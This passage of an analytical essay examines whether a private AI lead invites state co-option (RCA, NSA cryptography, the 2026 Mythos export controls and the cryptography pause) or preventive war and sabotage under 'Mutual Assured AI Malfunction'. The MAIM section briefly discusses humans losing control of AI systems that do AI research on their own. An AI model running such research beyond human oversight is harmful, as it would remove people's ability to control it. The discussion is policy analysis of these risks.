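A government has more ways to take over a private lead than a plotter or a thief does, and it seldom needs soldiers. It can use an old law, a contract, or a request that a company would be unwise to refuse. Governments seem to act when officials learn what the holder has, or that the holder is about to share it with people the government distrusts. If the monthly risk of co-option rose with a lead's age, governments would instead act more readily against old leads than new ones.

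### Degrees of control

Outright ownership is the most extreme form of co-option. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" hides the more useful questions of who keeps a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. A government can win any of these without buying a share:

| Form | What the government gains | What the holder still decides |
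|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Information, and a chance to object | Everything, at least formally |
| Privileged access | Use of the capability before the public has it | Whether and when to release it |
| Secrecy order | Power to forbid publication | Its own use, if it tells nobody |
| Export control | Power to forbid access by foreigners | Access for its own country's citizens |
| Ownership | A share of the votes and profits, or the whole company | Whatever the government's share leaves it |

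The ranking is rough because an export control can hurt a company far more than a small government shareholding would, and officials often combine several forms of control or threaten one to get another.

### The US Navy and RCA

The Alexanderson alternator, a very fast electrical generator made by General Electric (GE), was one of the most reliable ways to send radio messages across the Atlantic in the 1910s. GE delivered its first in 1906. British Marconi, the world's leading radio company, sought rights to an improved version in 1915, but the First World War interrupted the talks.

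When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over the country's radio stations. It wanted to keep them and supported a bill that would have made radio a naval monopoly. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919.

By then, GE and British Marconi were negotiating again, over a large order of alternators and exclusive rights to use them. At the end of March, Owen Young, a GE vice president, told the Navy about the proposed sale. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting navy secretary, asked GE to wait. In early April, two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, urged GE's executives to drop the deal and set up an American radio company instead.

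GE agreed, and in October 1919 it created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business the following month. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of the shares and required its directors to be American citizens. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative. Over the next two years RCA made agreements with AT&T, Westinghouse and others that pooled roughly 2,000 radio patents under American control.

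The Navy stepped in because a foreign company was about to get the alternator, and it acted within about two weeks of Young's message. The machine was 13 years old by then, but its age had little to do with the timing. Congress had refused the Navy ownership, so the Navy settled for persuading GE. GE had good reason to listen because the government was a major customer, and the company ended up with a dominant position in radio.

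The Navy had kept a private lead in radio out of British hands by making it larger and more concentrated in the United States, which later became a problem of its own. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners for restraining competition, and in 1932 GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their holdings in the company.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

The NSA had almost the reverse problem in the late 1970s, when it led in cryptography but university researchers who wanted to publish everything were catching up.

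In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their work on public-key cryptography. The following July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, warning that researchers who presented cryptography papers at an upcoming symposium might break weapons export rules. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead in October, but Hellman presented his students' papers for them on the advice of Stanford's lawyers.

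The government then tried secrecy orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, and an inventor who disobeys faces up to two years in prison. In April 1978 the office sent these orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had built a cheap voice scrambler. Both went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

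Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, turned to negotiation. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but the system depended on everyone capable of such research agreeing to take part, and their number kept growing.

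By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. In January 2000 it relaxed most of its export restrictions on encryption.

The publication of Diffie and Hellman's paper prompted the NSA's campaign, which began eight months later. Control then became harder as more people learned to do the research. RCA had been easier to arrange because GE was a single company selling large machines that it could refuse to ship, whereas a mathematical idea can be sent in a letter. Modern AI models fall between the two cases. Only a few companies can build the best ones, but discoveries made with them may be as easy to copy as Diffie and Hellman's paper.

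### The US government and AI models in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the government use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and defence officials objected to a supplier setting such limits. The dispute was about access to a model that the government already had. The arguments over Mythos and cryptography that followed were about what others should be allowed to have:

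| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic starts using an early version of Mythos Preview internally |
| March 26 | News of Mythos leaks |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access to it |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order on government access to new models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdraws both |
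| June 30 | The department lifts the restriction, and the models return the next day |
| October | Anthropic's research on breaking ciphers is on hold, according to an anonymous source |
| November | Google's similar research comes to a near standstill, according to anonymous sources |
| December 2 | US agencies reveal that AI companies have found weaknesses in current cryptography |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for a pause |
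| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| December 8 | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down |

The administration had favoured light regulation before Mythos. It withdrew a first version of the June order in late May and signed a slightly different one days later. According to the Stimson Center, the order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for screening models. But The Cairo Review notes that companies could choose whether to give the government 30 days of access before release, and calls this "state access without formal state control". Some AI executives reportedly believed that the government expected them to take part anyway.

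Ten days later the government used a much stronger tool. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without a new law or general rule. The article calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the letter.

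The letter covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic found the restriction too complicated to apply user by user, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government later allowed selected trusted partners to have access. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

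The rules that Kwon and Casper examined barely covered internal models. This letter did cover them, but its restrictions depended on nationality, so American staff could in principle have kept using Mythos 5 while the public went back to weaker models. As a result, a measure meant to improve security widened the gap between the models available inside Anthropic and those available to the public for 18 days.

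The Cairo Review wrote that the expectation that companies would give officials early access to their models was beginning to resemble an informal review before release. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without making it public.

### The cryptography request

The most secretive episode began in the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

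The NSA and two other federal bodies announced on December 2 that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier.

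In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the companies said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

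*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should make such decisions.

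On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The denial is weaker than it sounds because, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography research. Several news organisations have reported the request from their own sources, so it very probably happened. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies fully complied.

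### How long governments took to act

The dates of Claude Mythos Preview's first internal use and of the leak allow a rough test of whether governments co-opt a technology because time has passed or because new information has emerged. The first date comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on the model, and the second from Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026).

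| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use of Mythos | Leak | 30 |
| First internal use of Mythos | Announcement | 42 |
| Announcement of Mythos | June 2 order | 56 |
| Release of Fable 5 | Commerce Department's letter | 3 |
| Commerce Department's letter | End of the restriction | 18 |

The department sent its letter 108 days after Mythos was first used internally. Officials acted because Amazon had just told them about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not because of how much time had passed. With a different tip-off, the letter might have come in April or not at all.

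Anthropic may have briefed officials on Mythos before April 7, in which case the government took longer than 56 days to respond to what it knew. In the cryptography case, officials learned of the discoveries long before the public did. If Anthropic's research was on hold by the end of October, the state intervened at least 32 days before the December 2 announcement, so counting from public disclosure would give a negative delay. The companies say they reported the discoveries promptly but won't say when they made them, so outsiders can't calculate how old the lead was when the NSA acted.

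The relevant period begins when officials learn of a capability, which fits the view that a lead's length does not itself cause instability. A company's own statements can bring government control sooner. The Cairo Review argues that when Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, it conceded the main premise of state control. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has objected to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons for a similar reason, since the US government took sole charge of nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Act.

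The essay lists four things that could push Washington towards a fuller takeover: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and military dependence on AI. Any of the first three could happen in the first week of a new lead, but military dependence takes years to build up. Once commanders rely on a company's models for targeting or logistics, the state will want guaranteed access and the power to overrule the company. A lead that has lasted long enough for the military to depend on it is therefore more exposed to these demands.

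Co-option may also be becoming more likely for every AI company. The Commerce Department had to work out in June how to apply export controls to a model, so it could now send a second letter much faster. That raises the risk as much for a model finished last week as for one a company has held for a year, just as better tools for finding flaws shortened the lifespans of both old and new exploits.

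### Soft nationalization

The Cairo Review calls this gradual growth of state control "soft nationalization" and predicts that it will continue. In the first stage, the government monitors companies through tests and reports. It then sets conditions on training and releasing models, such as who may use their most dangerous abilities. Later stages add classified projects, secure facilities and priority government access to computing power. The companies would end up like defence contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state. Formal nationalization would become a serious option only if there were a crisis or these measures failed.

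The essay appeared before the cryptography dispute, which followed its predictions closely. A first look at discoveries belongs to the visibility stage, and clearances for researchers would bring part of the companies' work into the classified world. However, soft nationalization can reverse, as it did in cryptography between 1978 and 2000. The government lifted its June restriction within three weeks, and Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become binding.

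China already supervises its private AI companies much more tightly. The government can steer them through registration rules, public contracts and the supply of computing power, so it has less need to seize one. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who made the company worth controlling. According to the essay, Beijing is more likely to err by gradually over-controlling companies, and Washington by leaving them alone until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention.

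How destabilizing co-option is depends partly on how well the government has prepared. A government that has tested models for years under published rules can tighten its control without much disruption, while one that has ignored them until it gets an alarming phone call may act within hours on disputed evidence. A long lead can therefore end in a larger shock if officials do nothing in the meantime, but it also gives them time to prepare.

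### Whether the public should own the companies

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman considers this a question of sovereignty, because a few private owners control what the essay describes as a weapon of mass destruction while their products become embedded in the security state. As evidence of the danger, Ackerman cites the belief of some Anthropic researchers that AI could cause human extinction, and a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman argues that owners who accept such risks on everyone's behalf have no claim to keep the technology.

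Ackerman relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Using it to take control of private technology would face serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

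Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version in which the public would own half of each large AI company. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block a decision but couldn't impose one alone. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a "public option", in which public institutions build models that compete with private ones. Swiss universities released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025. A public model reduces a private lead only if it comes close to the best private models, and building one that good would take far more money than Switzerland spent.

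Public stakes have support on the right as well as the left. Trump administration officials held early talks with AI companies in 2026 about acquiring shares or a portion of their profits, and the administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, whereas in the Cairo Review essay it means control without ownership. Thierer argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also argues that it would gain influence over a technology people use to speak and get information. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to businesses generally.

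Ackerman has the stronger argument about accountability, because private owners do impose risks on people who never agreed to them. But Thierer is more convincing about the effects of a government takeover. Transferring shares gives the capability a more powerful owner without making it smaller or less exclusive. A passive 50% stake might even make matters worse, because a government that profits from a company's lead has a reason to protect the company from competitors.

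### Whether co-option ends the private lead

The argument that state control is stabilizing is fairly strong for cryptography. Companies are bad at defending themselves against foreign intelligence services, and the NSA can help protect them. The NSA also issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their plans too. By contrast, the NSA kept the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years and disclosed it only after it was stolen.

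But the NSA, which wants the first look, also breaks codes. It had reportedly been using Mythos to search for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If it learned of a new attack before anyone else, it could warn the users of the affected system or read their messages. The private lead would still exist, but the NSA would decide whether to share it, and under the proposed rules outsiders might not know that it had made that choice.

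Government control also affects who can object. Courts and congressional committees can supervise an intelligence agency in ways they can't supervise a company, but only if they know what to ask about. VandeHei compares the unpublicised scrutiny of models to "a secret regulatory regime", but judges the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Officials may be making good decisions that nobody else can check, and their successors may use the same powers differently. Several companies that answer to one agency also check each other less than independent rivals would.

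Secrecy can do harm even when officials behave well. One of the sources in Geo News warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The other said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers worked on the same problems at full speed while the Americans paused, a 90-day lead would shrink to about 30 days after two months and disappear after three. The 90-day estimate is for general ability, so the lead in cryptography could be longer or shorter. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because, as he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

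Some Chinese analysts already take the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that the American state controls its AI companies, much as some Americans assume that Beijing controls China's. A rival government that saw Mythos as a commercial product in April had more reason by December to see it as part of the American arsenal, even if the model had not changed.

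## Whether rivals attack before the lead grows

A government that regards another country's private lead as a weapon can try to match it, live with it, or attack before it grows. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to agree on one.

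A rival may attack before the lead grows because of a commitment problem, meaning that the state gaining power can't bind itself to honour a deal later. It would promise generous terms for ever to prevent a war today, but once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore fight now to avoid a worse peace later, whether or not it expects to be attacked. This can happen even when both sides agree exactly on how strong each is now and will become.

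### When fighting pays

Suppose two states divide one unit of value every period, and each values a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now. The whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If war destroys a fifth of all value, the winner gets 8, so fighting is worth 8p to a state that wins with probability p.

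The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance from next period on. Fighting now is worth 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 to it. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every offer, so from next period it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. This period, it can hand over at most the whole unit. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, which is less than 4.8, so the declining state fights.

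The result changes if the chance of winning falls by three points a period. Next period's fight is then worth 8 × 0.57 = 4.56, and the best offer rises to 1 + 0.9 × 4.56 = 5.10. The rising state can keep the peace by giving up about 0.70 of this period's unit.

| The declining state's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 30% next period | 4.8 | 3.16 | War |
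| Falls slowly, from 60% to 57% next period | 4.8 | 5.10 | Peace |
| The same slow fall nine periods later, from 33% to 30% | 2.64 | 3.16 | Peace |
| Stays at 60% next period, then falls to 30% | 4.8 | 5.32 | Peace for now |

The slow decline ends at the same 30% as the sudden one, but war is never the better choice during it. In this example, a drop of more than about seven percentage points in a single period is enough to cause war, however long the rivalry has lasted.

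The last row of the table shows how war can follow a long peace. If both states know that the sudden drop will come in ten years, the declining state does best to wait until just before then to attack. The date of the drop determines when the war starts, though an observer might think that pressure had been building for years.

Who makes the offers also matters. Powell worked out the most that a rising state could credibly concede, which is everything beyond what it could secure by fighting. After the sudden drop in the example, the rising state could secure 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, leaving up to 4.4 for the declining state. The best peaceful offer is then 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, slightly more than the 4.8 from fighting, so the states might avoid war. In general, war is unavoidable when

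δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

B is the value of the whole stream, δ is the discount factor, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures what the two states together save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 1.84 and the right side is 2. War becomes certain only if the declining state's chance of winning falls below about 28%.

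The destructiveness of war matters as much as the speed of the shift. With Fearon's order of offers and the same sudden drop, fighting is the better choice until war would destroy about 70% of all value. War between two states that can devastate each other with nuclear weapons would probably destroy more than that, so they may tolerate shifts that would once have led to war.

Powell describes another way war can start, which depends on how long a standoff is expected to last rather than how long it has already lasted. Suppose the two states must spend 0.3 of a unit on arms each period to deter each other, while a war would cost 2 and end the threat. At today's value, ten periods of arms cost 1.95, slightly less than the war, but eleven cost 2.06, slightly more. A standoff that seems likely to go on indefinitely is therefore more dangerous than one expected to end soon.

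Scholars disagree about how often such calculations have caused wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, in which a state attacks to keep a rival from growing stronger. *Historical Trends on Preemption* notes that many political scientists think such wars are rare, but lists governments that considered one, including those of Poland and France, which thought about attacking Hitler's Germany. According to Levy, in *Preventive War*, limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they take a rival across an important military threshold, such as getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either was operating.

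### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 both superpowers had reason to see themselves as the declining state. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 50 in mid-1948, so the Soviet Union could expect its position to worsen until it had a bomb of its own. The United States could expect to lose much of its advantage when that happened.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The United States would give up its bombs once an inspection system was working. According to Military History Online, American planners assumed their monopoly would last no more than five years, and the plan would have kept the world at one nuclear power. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, but the United States refused.

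Both demands make sense as responses to a commitment problem. The Americans would have had little protection against a secret Soviet programme if they disarmed first, while accepting inspectors first would have required the Soviets to trust the Americans to disarm later. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes gain by giving away part of what will make it strong, because its promises then become believable. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have done this only after the Soviet Union had given up its own chance to catch up.

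Congress restricted sharing further with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which cut off atomic secrets even to Britain. Britain had helped to develop the bomb, and a few months later it decided to build its own.

Stalin had already started a crash programme. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put the security chief Lavrentiy Beria in charge of a committee with almost unlimited resources. Soviet spies had supplied much of the information the programme's scientists needed. The most valuable leak came in June 1945, before the monopoly began, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and getting them took four years. The device they tested in August 1949 closely followed the design Fuchs had described.

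### American talk of preventive war

Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) found that the idea of striking the Soviet Union first was common among American officers. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported that offensive action was generally the only way to protect the United States from atomic attack. It wanted the country to redefine aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

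Much of this was about pre-emption, which means hitting an enemy who is about to attack. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force went further, arguing in a report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College.

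Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs read a later belief in deterrence back into these years, when military planners were more interested in winning a war than in deterring one. The planners were willing to strike first, but this was still far from a decision to do so.

The plans gave good reasons for restraint. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might unite people behind the government. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In the bargaining model, the United States had a large advantage but no way to turn it into victory without serious losses.

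The US nuclear monopoly also ended far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. A state that would attack just before a sudden loss of power will miss its chance if it expects that loss four years too late.

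The Soviet Union could have attacked Western Europe before the American stockpile grew, but it couldn't reach the factories that made the bombs, and it had lost tens of millions of people in the Second World War. Unlike the declining state in the model, it could also stop its decline by building its own bomb. If a rival can catch up with tolerable sacrifice, a growing lead gives it much less reason to fight.

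### When the tension rose

If the US nuclear monopoly had become more destabilizing as it aged, tension should have risen from 1945 to 1949 and eased once both sides had the bomb. Tension did rise during the monopoly. The superpowers quarrelled over Iran and Turkey in 1946, and the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. But the blockade ended peacefully in May 1949, while the United States still had its monopoly, and tension was worse in the years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

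Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* describes the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China as two new shocks for Truman in late 1949. His administration responded with NSC-68, a policy paper drafted mainly by the State Department official Paul Nitze and delivered in April 1950. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, recounts that Truman signed the paper only after North Korea invaded the South that June, and then tripled the next year's defence budget.

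Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that NSC-68 aimed to build such overwhelming strength that the Soviets would have to retreat without a fight, although historians often describe it as a plan to contain them. The article draws on his earlier essay "A 'Wasting Asset'", about American strategy as the nuclear advantage shrank between 1949 and 1954. Rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The Eisenhower administration had settled for a defensive policy by the end of 1954.

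The loudest calls for preventive war came about a year after the monopoly ended, when the United States still had many more bombs but could see its advantage shrinking. That timing fits the commitment problem better than the idea that pressure builds steadily under an exclusive lead. However, Matthews and Anderson both spoke during the Korean War, which would have made Americans more warlike in any case. Trachtenberg also traces the main danger of the Cold War to the dispute over Germany's future, in which the Soviets feared that the West would let its half become too strong and independent. The Berlin blockade grew out of that dispute, so the bomb can't explain all the tension of the monopoly years.

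### Striking on suspicion

In the simplest bargaining model, power shifts by itself and everyone sees it coming. The Soviet bomb, however, came from a deliberate, secret investment, and the United States learned of the test from radioactive debris that its aircraft collected days later. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts of power come from such military investments. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters a state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment can be hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it and present its rivals with the finished result. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

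The earlier numbers show how little suspicion is needed. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a chance q that its rival has a secret programme that will cut its own chance of winning from 60% to 30% next period. Otherwise nothing will change. Even if the rival hands over everything this period, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 4.8 + q × 2.4] = 5.32 − 2.16q

Once q exceeds about 24%, this is less than the 4.8 from fighting. If a government attacked whenever its suspicion reached 25%, and its suspicions were accurate on average, three in every four wars it started would be against rivals with no programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on such a suspicion and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

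Inspection can therefore prevent unnecessary wars. But better information doesn't always calm a dispute. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Openness works best when the rival can still choose to stop increasing its power. If that power is rising because of ordinary economic growth, there may be no decision that the threat of war could change.

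Advanced AI has features of both cases. A government can decide not to build a large data centre for military AI. But chips and methods that improve commercial products can also improve weapons, and a company may make the decisive advance while trying to build a better product.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states would rather sabotage a rival's AI projects than let the rival gain lasting dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival's project succeeds.

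Their greatest concern is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. In the bargaining example, if each period is a year, the annual decline would grow from three points, at which peace holds, to 30, at which war breaks out.

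A rival that trusted the leader's intentions completely might still attack to prevent an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who let such a process run at full speed would probably lose control of it, with disastrous results for every country.

They use this argument against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Satellites could easily see the site, and China would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed. They think the United States would do better to accept a standoff in which nobody tries to build superintelligence, while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing in other ways.

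*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff could be the default and describes how it could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the standoff has an advantage over a race, because deterrence slows both sides down whereas a race speeds them up.

Sabotage is tempting partly because it harms the attacker less than war would. Suppose the declining state loses 0.1 by attempting it, including the expected harm from retaliation, and a successful attempt cancels the next period's loss of power. Cancelling the sudden drop in the example would save 0.9 × (4.8 − 2.4) = 2.16, so the attempt is worth making if it has a 5% chance of success. Cancelling one step of the slow decline would save only 0.216, so the attempt would need a 46% chance. A state that would never go to war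 over a slow decline might therefore still sabotage its rival, but it has a much stronger reason to do so when the lead grows rapidly.

### Detection and thresholds

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China can't watch each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to be stable. A state that misses a real breakthrough may let its rival gain dominance, while a state that mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance may attack without cause. A Chinese purchase of advanced chips, for example, could be for a national cloud computing service.

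Chips and data centres are the easiest to observe, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American counterparts. Research is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Spying can raise tensions, since an agent who learns about a rival's progress may also steal the means of catching up.

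These difficulties are greatest for a private lead, because outsiders can't test a company's internal models. A company trying to avoid sabotage also has an incentive to make its progress look slower than it is. If its rivals know that, they will discount its reassurances and may again attack on mere suspicion, the problem Debs and Monteiro describe.

The trigger for sabotage is also hard to define. *Superintelligence Strategy* separates fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people, but companies are likely to move between the two gradually. Israel, by contrast, could plan its strikes on a reactor around the date it was due to start up. Amodei's remark that AI was writing most of Anthropic's code described assistance by the paper's definition, but a foreign intelligence service might not have understood it that way. AI Frontiers wants states to agree on clear thresholds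 for action and to track more than hardware, but if a threshold were published, developers could work right up to it.

### How sabotage could escalate

Cyberattacks may stop working as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if major projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. The example supports part of this argument. Even if its rival gave it everything in the current period, a state facing the sudden drop would choose sabotage over war only if sabotage had at least an 81% chance of working.

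But that assumes war would destroy a fifth of all value. A war between the United States and China could destroy far more than 70%, the point at which fighting is no longer worthwhile. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre might then lack credibility, in which case better security would end deterrence without causing a war. The leader could go ahead with development, and the rival would have to accept the result or launch a limited strike and risk escalation.

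AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. As a rough guide, Powell's model implies that no peaceful division is stable when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, assuming that war destroys a fifth of all value and both states are very patient.

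Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. It mainly leaves less room for a deal between states already in a dispute. For AI, the size of the advantage depends on whether sabotage also prevents the victim from hitting back. Disabling a data centre would leave a country's missiles and most of its hackers untouched.

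Sabotage may also achieve less the longer a lead lasts. In the first weeks, a rival might set the holder back badly by corrupting one model or destroying one cluster of servers. A year later, the holder may have copied the model to several sites and taught hundreds of people the methods behind it, so an attack would destroy equipment without removing the capability. A rival planning sabotage therefore has a reason to act early, if it knows there is something to attack.

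## Whether the lead in unreleased AI models is widening

An AI model can help its owner build a stronger model, so a lead in AI may be able to widen itself. By contrast, Greek fire did not help the Byzantines invent a better weapon, and an exploit against Windows doesn't reveal the next flaw. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could not yet build a successor without human help but were already doing a growing share of the development work.

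Rivals meanwhile copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows. Whether the lead widens depends on which process is faster.

### A rule for growth and decay

Suppose that a company's lead over its nearest rival grows each month by a share g, because the company uses its best model for research, and shrinks by a share d, because the rival catches up. After n months,

lead = starting lead × (1 + g − d)ⁿ

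These invented rates give very different results:

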